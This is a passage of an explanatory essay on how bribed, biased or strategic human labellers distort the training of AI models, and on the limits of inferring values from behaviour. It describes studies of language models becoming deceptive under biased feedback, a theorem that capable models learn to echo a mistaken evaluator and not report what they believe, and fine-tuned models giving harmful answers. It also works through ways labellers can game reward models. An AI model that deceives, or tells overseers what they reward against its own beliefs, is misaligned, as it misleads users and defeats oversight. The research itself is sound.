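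Most choices between answers don't lie on a single scale, which makes the problem harder. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that when there are three or more possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, a voting rule must either make one voter a dictator or sometimes reward a false ballot, unless it uses chance or excludes some outcomes in advance. The median avoids this problem only because a single scale limits the possible rankings, so that someone whose ideal is 8, for example, has to prefer 6 to 4.

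Labellers face the same temptation when they compare answers in pairs. Standard reward modelling can amount to a Borda count, which gives an answer one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this can give labellers a reason to misreport. Suppose three of five labellers rank answer B first, A second and C last, while the other two rank A first, B second and C last. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B drops to 6 points and A wins. They lie only about B and C, so a reviewer who checks their answers about A for favouritism would find nothing wrong.

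Steering the model with false answers is harder for labellers who don't know how others will answer or how the developer will combine the answers. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on that ignorance, much as security engineers warn against relying on secrecy.

### One labeller against the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how strategic labellers can influence a reward-trained model. In their setting, each labeller values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. The developer wants the model that gives the labellers the highest average value, but labellers may compare answers as if their weights were different.

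Labellers can exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer, even though each comparison records only a choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a mild preference sometimes picks the other answer, so a labeller with a mild preference can appear to have a much stronger one by always picking their favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can manipulate two existing methods. The first, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an answer and maximises the total value. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about detail and labeller 2 only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. With honest labels, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike politeness as much as labeller 2 likes it, their politeness weights cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.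 Labeller 1 gains 0.25 from the lie, and labeller 2 loses 0.5. A similar lie works against the second method, MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to protect the worst-off labeller.

A single labeller can also ruin the result for everyone else. The following figures adapt the paper's proof to eleven labellers, none of whom can claim a weight above 1:

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Ten honest labellers' weight | Strategic labeller's true weight | Strategic labeller's claimed weight |
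|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody values the third feature, but the strategic labeller claims to, so B wins by 0.999 to 0.99. The real total value falls from 0.99 to 0.01, while the labeller gains 0.01. Different numbers can bring the loss arbitrarily close to total.

This is a worst case. It requires the ten honest labellers to care so little that their combined weight is no more than the maximum one person can claim. If each had a weight of 1, a single false report couldn't outvote them.

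### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one under which no labeller gains by lying, will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof turns voting problems into reward-learning problems, so a strategyproof learner would give a strategyproof voting rule. Gibbard's later version of the theorem, which allows for chance, shows that any such rule must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed outcomes, or be a random mixture of these two kinds of rule.

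For example, ten labellers might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten rank the same compromise answer second, and it is worth 0.99 to each of them. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, but a rule that follows one labeller picks that labeller's favourite, which has a total value of about 1.

To avoid this cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

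1. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, choosing those that make the person's recorded choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. It puts a margin of error around each person's estimate.
3. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers, which gives a range of possible medians because the estimates are uncertain.
4. It scores every possible model by its value under the least favourable medians in that range, and picks the model with the highest score.

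In the eleven-labeller example, the median weight on the third feature is zero, so the false claim has no effect.

If the reported weights were known exactly, labellers would never gain by lying. In practice, an estimation error can change the sign of a median and create a small incentive to lie. The gain is at most of the order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the things a model might do. Quadrupling n halves this limit.

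If everyone is honest, the loss in average value is at most of the order

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n)

where κ* is similar to κ but covers only the best model's behaviour. The first term shrinks as labellers join, because the median gets closer to the average. The second grows with k, so a developer who doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total, to stop it growing.

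The method further assumes that a model can adjust each feature independently. That is unlikely for a chatbot, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. The method also assumes that values are linear in known features and that the labellers represent the population the model is meant to serve.

### Following a random labeller

Ordinary reward modelling pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that on average the resulting model benefits and harms people as if it picked a random labeller for each request and followed that person's choice. They too assume linear values, and they also assume that the requests the model receives in use resemble those in training.

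This arrangement is strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Each label then shows only which answer the labeller chose, not how strongly they prefer it, so nobody can exaggerate. The result applies to a model that gives each answer as often as its scores imply, not to one that always picks the highest-scoring answer. With the first kind of model, the two labellers who lied about B and C would only make it give C more often when choosing between those two.

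The loss comes from ignoring how much people care. The model may follow a large majority's mild preference even when doing so seriously harms a few people. In theory the loss has no limit, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it was limited for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

When a randomly chosen labeller decides each request, a sponsor who pays labellers can predict how much influence the money will buy. If the sponsor pays a fifth of the people labelling a certain kind of request, it in effect decides a fifth of those requests.

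### Paying for honest answers

Another approach is to pay labellers for honesty. Developers usually can't check opinions against known answers, but they can compare them with other people's opinions. Peer prediction pays each person according to how well their answer predicts somebody else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proved in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) that honest reporting can then be a Nash equilibrium, which means nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

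Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and each rater judges an answer correctly 80 percent of the time. A rater who judges an answer good should expect another rater to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. The payment system therefore treats a report of "good" as a 68 percent forecast that the other rater will say "good", and a report of "bad" as a 32 percent forecast. It pays the rater 1 minus the squared error of the forecast.

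| What a rater who thinks the answer is good can do (invented figures) | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Say "good" when others are honest | 0.78 |
| Say "bad" when others are honest | 0.65 |
| Say "good" when everyone always says "good" | 0.90 |

A rater who lies alone earns less than an honest one, but a group that always says "good" earns more than honest raters and learns nothing about the answers. Nobody in the group has a reason to leave it, because saying "bad" when the others always say "good" pays only 0.54. Agreement between colluding experts misled the methods for combining their judgments, and here it also earns them a bonus.

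*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple version of the game and showed them their potential earnings. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people with no incentive to tell the truth were more truthful. Honesty took no effort in this game and the workers played many rounds, so the result may not carry over directly to a labelling job.

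Raters may also agree for reasons unrelated to quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) points out that they can base their answers on an obvious feature that everyone notices. In peer grading, according to *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), students could check only the grammar and still agree well. When a sponsor is involved, the shared cue could be the product's name.

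Newer payment schemes penalise uninformative agreement. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts a bonus-penalty payment to the comparisons used for reward models. A labeller earns a bonus for matching one person's answer and pays a penalty for matching another's. The comparisons are chosen so that honest labellers should match the first person more often. If everyone always gives the same answer, the bonus and penalty cancel out. Truth-telling pays best among the equilibria in which all labellers use the same strategy. This result does not cover a paid bloc that follows its own strategy while others answer honestly.

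Other guarantees depend on how people value the money and form their opinions. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025), earlier mechanisms assume that a labeller's satisfaction rises in proportion to their score. That assumption fails if, say, a platform pays a bonus only above a certain score. The paper proposes a mechanism for yes-or-no questions that doesn't need this assumption. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that people with borderline opinions may gain by misreporting, even when the mechanism gives people with clear-cut opinions reason to answer truthfully.

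Even if raters couldn't collude, a sponsor could pay them to lie and accept a smaller bonus. In the example, lying reduces a rater's bonus by 0.13 per answer, so any bribe above that makes it worthwhile. The developer could raise the payments, but it would be bidding against a sponsor without knowing how much the sponsor would pay.

### Truthful answers from people with a stake

Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to misreport a preference, but they don't account for where the preference came from. In the theorems behind these methods, a labeller's true preference is whatever outcome they want, for any reason. A labeller who earns a commission on a product may really want the chatbot to recommend it as strongly as possible, and under a strategyproof method their best strategy is to report that preference truthfully.

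In the brand example, suppose the sponsor offers a commission to the labeller who would have said 2, and that labeller now wants a 10. The reports become 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the median rises from 4 to 6. If the labeller at 3 also gets a commission and wants a 10, the median rises to 8. The mean rises from 4.6 to 6.2 and then to 7.6, so the median gives no better protection here than the mean. The median limits how far one person can move the result by exaggerating, but a sponsor who recruits enough labellers can move it without anyone exaggerating.

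The person who collects the labels can also steer the result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who decides which people judge which items. If Alice tends to call health answers unsafe and Bob tends to call political answers unsafe, the collector can give each of them the topic they judge harshly. Both answer truthfully, and their workloads stay the same.

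Liu and colleagues tested this on recorded safety judgments of chatbot answers, using people's past judgments to predict who would object to what. Compared with neutral assignments, steering raised the share of answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one design and 5 to 9 points in three others, although one of the smaller increases could have been chance. Each person's workload, the number of judgments per answer and the demographic mix of each answer's judges stayed the same, so an audit of those counts would have found nothing wrong. In a second test, on ratings of road hazards, they reduced the effect by setting some assignments with a rule that ignored past judgments. The experiments simulated deliberate steering, but nobody profited from it, whereas a corrupt collector would be like a court clerk who takes bribes to send cases to a lenient judge.

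### Training on biased users

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested what happens when some people giving feedback sincerely approve of bad answers. They had language models invent about 20,000 users seeking help from an AI therapist in 50 situations. In one, an office worker with a history of alcoholism has a strong urge to drink after work. GPT-4o-mini played the users, some benign and some biased, and rated the replies of an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B.

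The researchers then trained the assistant on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. A second training method, KTO, also used the lowest-rated conversations as examples to avoid. The researchers varied the share of biased users and measured how often the trained assistant's final answer contradicted the belief shown in its reasoning.

| Biased users | Deception rate, top-rated conversations only | Deception rate, KTO |
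|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that 10 percent biased users is enough to make the model more dishonest. They also report that scores on a separate honesty test fell with only 5 percent biased users, from 47.8 to 44.9 with the first method and from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO.

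The evidence for a threshold of 10 percent is weak. The deception test has only about 180 scenarios, so chance could easily move a rate near 30 percent by three points, and the first method's rate falls again at 20 percent. The overall rise up to 100 percent is more convincing. The KTO comparison has another problem, because the paper gives identical results for both methods at 0 percent, in every subcategory, although the methods train differently. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, using only top-rated conversations, had mixed results. The deception rate was 20.6 percent with no biased users, 25.0 percent when a fifth of users were biased, and 22.2 percent when half were.

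The assistant's instructions also described each user's preferences and told it to maximise them, so some of the bad training examples came from these instructions as well as from the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users don't capture the variety of real people.

These users weren't paid and weren't trying to change the model. They gave high ratings to what they liked, so the experiment tests a sincere, systematic bias rather than strategic lying or self-dealing. A strategyproof method would have given them no reason to answer differently.

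### Evaluators with aims of their own

Most research on gaming treats it as a contest between an evaluator and the person being evaluated. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) adds a third party, society, which delegates the evaluation to evaluators such as judges, schools and employers, whose aims may differ from the public's.

One framework sorts a person's possible situations into four overlapping sets: those society wants the evaluation to approve, those the evaluator wants to approve, those that actually pass, and those the person could reach with some effort. For example, a law firm might favour applicants who grew up playing golf because it wants recruits from wealthy families. An excellent applicant who takes golf lessons to get the job games the firm's test but serves society's aim of hiring good lawyers.

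Applied to the permit office, the framework separates cases that look alike in the records:

| Deserves a permit | Official gains by approving | Approved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A deserving firm pays a bribe anyway |
| Yes | No | No | A deserving firm refuses to pay |
| No | Yes | Yes | A weak application comes with a bribe |
| No | Yes | No | A supervisor overrules the bribed official |

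Laufer and colleagues observe that, if nobody intervenes on society's behalf, a gap between what the evaluator wants and what passes is noise in the evaluation. When the evaluator wants something different from what society wants, that often points to bias. In a corrupt office, supervisors' corrections can also look like noise, and a learner may discard them as errors if they are rare.

Grade inflation is their example of an evaluator and subject who both gain at society's expense. Students want high grades, and a university that awards them gets happier graduates, better teaching evaluations and perhaps larger donations. A study they cite of 200 American institutions found that the share of A grades rose from 15 percent in 1960 to 43 percent in 2009. Employers lose a useful way to tell graduates apart, but they have no part in the grading. In bribery too, the firm and the official often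 both benefit, and neither has a reason to report it. The children in Luzerne had strong reason to complain, but many had no lawyer to complain for them.

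## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal values

The last example stated what society wanted and what the official wanted, which made it easy to sort the permit decisions, but a learner sees only the decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of decisions can reveal what a person wanted unless the learner also makes assumptions that the decisions can't confirm.

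### Planners and rewards

The proof splits a person into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns those wants into conduct, and it includes everything about how the person decides, such as skill, false beliefs and weakness of will. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, then

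π = p(R)

The learner has to infer R but can observe only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best case, in which the learner already knows π perfectly.

The first half of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π proves this. It fits every R, so the policy rules out no reward. The second half is that for any planner that can produce π, there is a reward that makes it do so. This is true by definition, because "can produce π" means producing it for at least one reward. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

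Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves a person's conduct unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes other ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof of conditions under which what a learner infers from several environments will transfer to new ones. But if the learner doesn't know how the person plans, the planner that ignores its reward fits their conduct in every environment.

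### One officer, three explanations

Suppose a permit officer approves everyone who pays him and decides all other applications correctly. At least three explanations predict exactly this conduct.

| What the officer wants | How he decides | What a machine with the same goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To serve the public | Correctly, except that he can't resist a payment | Approve deserving applications and refuse weak ones, whoever pays |
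| Money | Takes every bribe, and decides the other cases correctly to avoid suspicion | Sell approvals and avoid suspicion |
| To harm the public | Gets his aim backwards and does good by mistake, except that he can't resist a payment | Refuse deserving applications and approve weak ones |

The would-be saboteur in the last row has the planner and reward of the public servant in the first row, both with their signs reversed. R is the public's interest and p is the public servant's planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Given the reversed reward −R, this planner produces −p(−R) = p(R), which is the public servant's original conduct. The same construction works for any planner and any reward.

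Most people would dismiss the saboteur at once and hesitate between the other two. But they couldn't base that judgment on the officer's decisions, which would be the same in all three cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, which fit any policy whatsoever:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless. The officer approves payers much as a vending machine releases a drink.
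- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The officer wants each decision exactly as he makes it.
- Both the reward and the planner are the reverse of those in the previous pair. The officer dislikes every decision he makes and always picks the option he likes least.

A machine that adopted the goal that the second of these pairs assigns to the officer would copy all his decisions, including the bribed ones, as in imitation learning. If it adopted the reversed reward instead, it would do the opposite of whatever he did.

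### How wrong a machine could be

Armstrong and Mindermann's bound on the possible damage comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive false reward signals. "Corruption" here means sensor faults, software bugs and agents tampering with their own reward, not misconduct. In one example, a household robot stands in the shower and short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward.

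Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the true rewards from the start. For any possible world, they construct a second world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent still receives the same signals. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds.

Suppose a machine decides 100 permit applications and earns 1 for each decision that serves the public. If it earns 70 in one world, it earns 30 in the mirror world. The best possible score is 100 in both, so its regret is 30 in one and 70 in the other. The two regrets always add up to 100, which means that one of them must be at least 50. In general,

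worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy

Flipping a coin would earn 50 on average in either world, so in this example no method can guarantee a better result than a coin.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a learner that observes a person of unknown rationality is in the same position as an agent with an unreliable reward signal. Whatever the learner does, some reward that fits the person's conduct would give it at least half the maximum regret. This limits what anyone can guarantee, but a learner that happened to assume the right goal would still do well.

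### Why simple explanations don't help

Results of this kind usually stop applying once a learner prefers simple explanations (Occam's razor). The explanation that someone is a saboteur who keeps doing good by mistake seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has four steps:

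1. A very short program can apply a planner to a reward to get the policy. No pair that fits the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its reverse, so the public servant and the saboteur are about equally complex.
4. A sensible account of a person is probably longer than a degenerate one, because it must state how strong each bias is and when it appears.

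The last step of the argument cites an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of these people would have to include such details. People also change their minds about what is rational, and ideas of rationality differ between cultures, so the account must answer questions that behaviour leaves open.

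In an invented example, the shortest description of a degenerate pair takes 1,020 bits, while the public servant and the saboteur each take about 1,100. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit, so the degenerate pair starts about a trillion trillion times as likely as either of the others. Observing more decisions does not change that ratio, because all three explanations predict the same decisions.

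One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct account of the officer is the single character 0 and every other account is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and call their simplicity results "semi-formal". They limit the results to "reasonable" languages, in which simple steps such as reversing a reward take little code, but rely on intuition to judge how little is enough. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are more complex.

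The objection doesn't affect the first theorem or the regret bound, because neither depends on simplicity. It is also little practical help to a developer, because choosing a language that gives public service a short description and sabotage a long one means deciding the answer in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that other measures of complexity fail too, including one that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

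### The officer's values and the intended standard

Even if a learner overcame these problems and correctly inferred that the officer wanted money, it would have learned the wrong goal for deciding permits. A machine that adopted his goal would sell approvals, and might do so more efficiently than he did.

Officials' decisions pose a difficulty separate from the theorem. A household robot that infers what its owner wants for dinner has finished its task, because the owner's wants are the standard. An official's job is to apply the law, and even an honest official may have aims that are not part of the law. Ciavarella's "zero tolerance" would have been such an aim even if he had never taken any money. A learner must therefore infer the official's goals from his decisions, and then infer the intended standard from those goals.

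Knowing that the officer wanted money is still useful. If the learner could identify which applicants had paid, it could stop treating their approvals as evidence about the law and learn from his other decisions.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks whose standard a label represents when people rate a chatbot's answers, and describes three roles that labellers can play. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The last column of the table applies these roles to permits.

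| Model | What a label represents | When designers may overrule it | What a bribed permit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own judgment, applied to cases they have no time for | Whenever they disagree | A departure from the lawmakers' instructions |
| Evidence | Information about a fact or about the community's views | When other evidence outweighs it | Evidence of a payment, not of a safe building |
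| Authority | A decision by people with the standing to make it | Not merely because they disagree | An abuse of the power to decide |

Coyne finds the extension model in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, where the researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. The researchers tended to reject labellers who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. That same year, Anthropic researchers came closer to the evidence model by letting workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Under the authority model, a randomly chosen, representative group of labellers acts as a kind of "mini-legislature".

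The choice of model affects how a developer should handle suspected misconduct. Under the extension model, the motive hardly matters, because the designers can correct any label they disagree with. Under the evidence model, it matters a great deal, because a payment breaks the link between the label and the fact. Under the authority model, an unusual label may be a legitimate minority view, so before discarding it the developer would need evidence that someone had paid for it. The labellers' authority also depends on how the developer chose them, so a sponsor who recruits favourable labellers undermines it.

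One permit decision can involve all three roles. Whether the building's beams will hold is a question of evidence, whether the street should have tall buildings at all is a question for someone with authority, and whether the application follows the agency's policy is a question of extension. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for different qualities, since labellers with vague instructions may each answer a different question. Similarly, a permit file that says only "approved" doesn't show which question the officer answered, even if the officer is honest.

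### Assumptions about people

The theorem applies to people too, yet they constantly judge what others want and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a few of them into learners.

The values a learner infers for the permit officer depend on what it assumes about his behaviour. If it assumes that people are good at getting what they want, it will infer that he wants money. If it assumes that officials mean to do their duty, it will infer that he wants to serve the public but can't resist payments. Both assumptions rule out the saboteur, but no permit decision could show which one is right. Even a nearly correct assumption may not be good enough. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that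 inferred rewards can be very sensitive to errors in the assumed model of behaviour.

Looking at how a person reached a decision could help reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confident betting, that he probably has the two cards.

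If we could read Alice's reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to know what the steps in the reasoning mean, which is hard to establish for a human brain. A log showing that a permit officer approved a building without opening the drawings would be similar evidence, but he may have skipped them out of laziness rather than corruption.

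### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

Another reply is to learn a person's planner from tasks where their goals are known, and then use it to infer their goals elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving through small grid worlds, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. The 12 types of simulated people were rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of the types also chose their moves with some randomness. The biases were systematic errors, and nobody acted for private gain at another's expense.

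A neural network used 7,000 examples with known goals to learn how each type planned, then inferred the goals behind 1,000 others. In other versions, the learner was given no examples with known goals and relied on assumptions instead. The scores measure how much of the maximum reward a planner could earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

| What the learner knew or assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
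|---|---|
| The goals behind 7,000 examples | 89.5% |
| People are close to rational, with adjustments learned from their behaviour | 86.4% |
| People choose better actions more often, with some randomness | 79.7% |
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Nothing about how rational people are | 2.6% |

The last row shows what we would expect from the theorem. The learner that assumed nothing about rationality was also better than the others at predicting people's moves. When the simulated person was rational, it predicted 72.4 percent of moves in new grids, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started by assuming near-rationality. Its accurate predictions therefore did not show that it had inferred the right goals.

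Training the neural network on known goals helped, but the network still planned imperfectly. For the rational person, an exact planning model recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the network trained on known goals recovered 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues, who tested only simulated people, concluded that the loss from imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

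The method assumes that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. An agency could give the permit officer practice cases, where he has every reason to look competent and nobody offers a bribe, and measure his ordinary mistakes. If he wrongly approved 5 percent of weak applications in practice and 30 percent at work, his ordinary mistakes wouldn't explain the difference. But time pressure might, and an officer who knows he is being tested may be more careful. The practice cases also wouldn't show how he responds to money.

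### Decisions under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that difficult cases can reveal more about a person's values than easy ones. Nearly everyone would approve a building that is certainly safe. But if it has a 70 percent chance of being safe, an officer's decision depends on how they weigh a wrong approval against a wrong refusal.

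Let q(x) be the chance that approval is correct given the file x. If a wrong approval costs c and a wrong refusal costs 1 − c, the officer minimises the expected cost by approving whenever q(x) is at least c. An officer who approves at 80 percent and above treats a wrong approval as four times as bad as a wrong refusal (0.8 against 0.2). To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs about

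log(2/δ) / (ε × p_c)

decisions, where p_c measures how many cases fall near the threshold. If the chances of safety are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent probability. If every case is certain, none falls near the threshold and no number of decisions will do.

Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to groups, for example to check whether a doctor applies different thresholds to patients with and without insurance. The method could also compare applicants who pay with those who don't, but only if somebody knows who paid. An officer who requires an 80 percent chance of safety from most applicants but only 30 percent from those who pay is treating them differently.

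The method also assumes that the officer always prefers a correct decision to an incorrect one. This rules out both the saboteur and an officer who cares only about money before the learner has seen any evidence. If an officer approved every payer, however dangerous the building, the method would put his threshold for payers near zero and treat this as an extreme fear of refusing a safe building. Researchers who try to tell judges' mistakes from their aims in bail cases face a similar choice.

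The learner must also know the true chance of safety in each case. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that this method, like several others, assumes that a person's way of deciding stays the same over time. That assumption would be wrong for an officer who stopped taking bribes whenever inspectors were in the building.

### Concealment, written rules and condemnation

A learner could look at evidence beyond the decisions, such as whether the officer hides the payments, the written permit rules, and whether people who hear about the bribes condemn them.

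Concealment is also behaviour, so it can't settle what the officer wanted. The officer might have hidden the money out of shame at giving in to temptation, or only to avoid prison. Concealment is better evidence of the standard officials are held to. If they mostly hide what others would punish, hidden payments suggest which decisions broke the rules. A learner that relies on this assumption would miss bribes in places where nobody bothers to hide them, and could mistake honest secrets for violations.

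A learner could use written rules without inferring the officer's goals, but the rules need interpretation. The learner would need examples to know when separating a child from the parents is "necessary" under Pennsylvania law, and the examples from Luzerne were Ciavarella's decisions.

Everitt and colleagues show when outside judgments could be enough to learn the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so it has nothing to check a false signal against. They consider agents that can also learn about a situation from other sources, such as stories about how people behave or occasional careful evaluations by humans. If at most q of the sources are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward as long as each situation has either a source known to be safe or more than 2q sources, in which case most of them must be right.

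The sources here are situations an agent can be in, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. Five reviewers are enough if at most two could be corrupt. Three of the five care-home inspectors took money, so guaranteeing the right answer would have required seven.

The proof assumes that honest sources never make mistakes, so they always agree. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for sensor faults but say that human misjudgment probably needs different assumptions. Somebody must also know q, the limit on corrupt sources. Without that limit, the agent can't tell a world with no corrupt sources from one where all of them are corrupt in the same way. Public condemnation of a corrupt official is therefore good evidence only if most of the people judging him are independent of him and know what he did. In Luzerne, for example, Ciavarella's harshness was popular while the payments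 were secret.

### Models that predict their evaluator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) presents a theorem about developers who want a model to report the truth it has learned. The paper calls an answer honest if it states what the model considers most likely. An honest answer can still be wrong, as in one of the paper's examples, where a football referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal.

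In their setting, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model will predict the evaluator's opinion instead of reporting its own. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model can see, the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept differs from the answer most likely to be true.

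Suppose the evaluator is a bribed officer and the model has to say whether buildings are safe. Alder Construction submits 100 designs. Only 40 are safe, and the drawings show which, but the officer marks all 100 as safe. A model that answers honestly is rewarded for 40 designs, while one that always says "safe" is rewarded for all 100.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If an honest officer misjudges 10 of the 100 designs at random, honest answers earn a reward for 90 of them. The model can't improve on that because it can't predict which designs the officer will misjudge. The same is true of occasional bribes that are unrelated to the model's inputs.

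A robustly capable model gives the answers that earn the most reward, which are the evaluator's answers. An earlier theorem shows that such a model must also have an accurate internal picture of its environment, which includes the correct answer whenever the available information settles the question. When the evaluator is predictably wrong, the answer the model gives therefore differs from the one in its internal picture.

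The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions:

- The model must answer optimally under every relevant change in its environment. This is what "robustly capable" means, and real systems only approximate it.
- The best policy must depend on the environment, so that the model can't succeed without learning how the environment works.
- The model's answers must not affect the environment on the way to earning the reward. A system that answers questions about safety might meet this condition, but one whose approvals determine what gets built, and which then earns rewards for the results, would not.

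Training on perfect labels doesn't remove the risk that a model learns to predict the evaluator instead of reporting the truth. Suppose the officer is honest and accurate throughout training but would take bribes later. A model that reports the truth and one that predicts the officer would give the same answers in training, so feedback on those answers couldn't distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable models may produce the one that predicts the evaluator. This is weaker than their result for learnable mistakes, where a robustly capable model always predicts the evaluator.

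Both results apply to training that uses only the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues hope researchers will find ways to use a model's internal workings as well, much as Alice's reasoning would reveal more than her poker move alone. Developers can also try describing the misconduct to the model during training. A model that accurately predicts a corrupt officer has learned something about which approvals he sells, and an investigator could use that information if there were a reliable way to extract it.

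## Language models fine-tuned on examples of misconduct

A language model trained on a corrupt office's records might learn to misbehave in ways that go beyond the office's favouritism. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect they named emergent misalignment. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the misconduct during training so that the model shows less of it when nobody asks.

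### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiment and rerun parts of it. In the training examples, users ask for help with a Python program, and the assistant always supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't request and isn't warned about. The researchers then ask the trained models eight open questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and have GPT-4o judge the answers. Models trained on the insecure code sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

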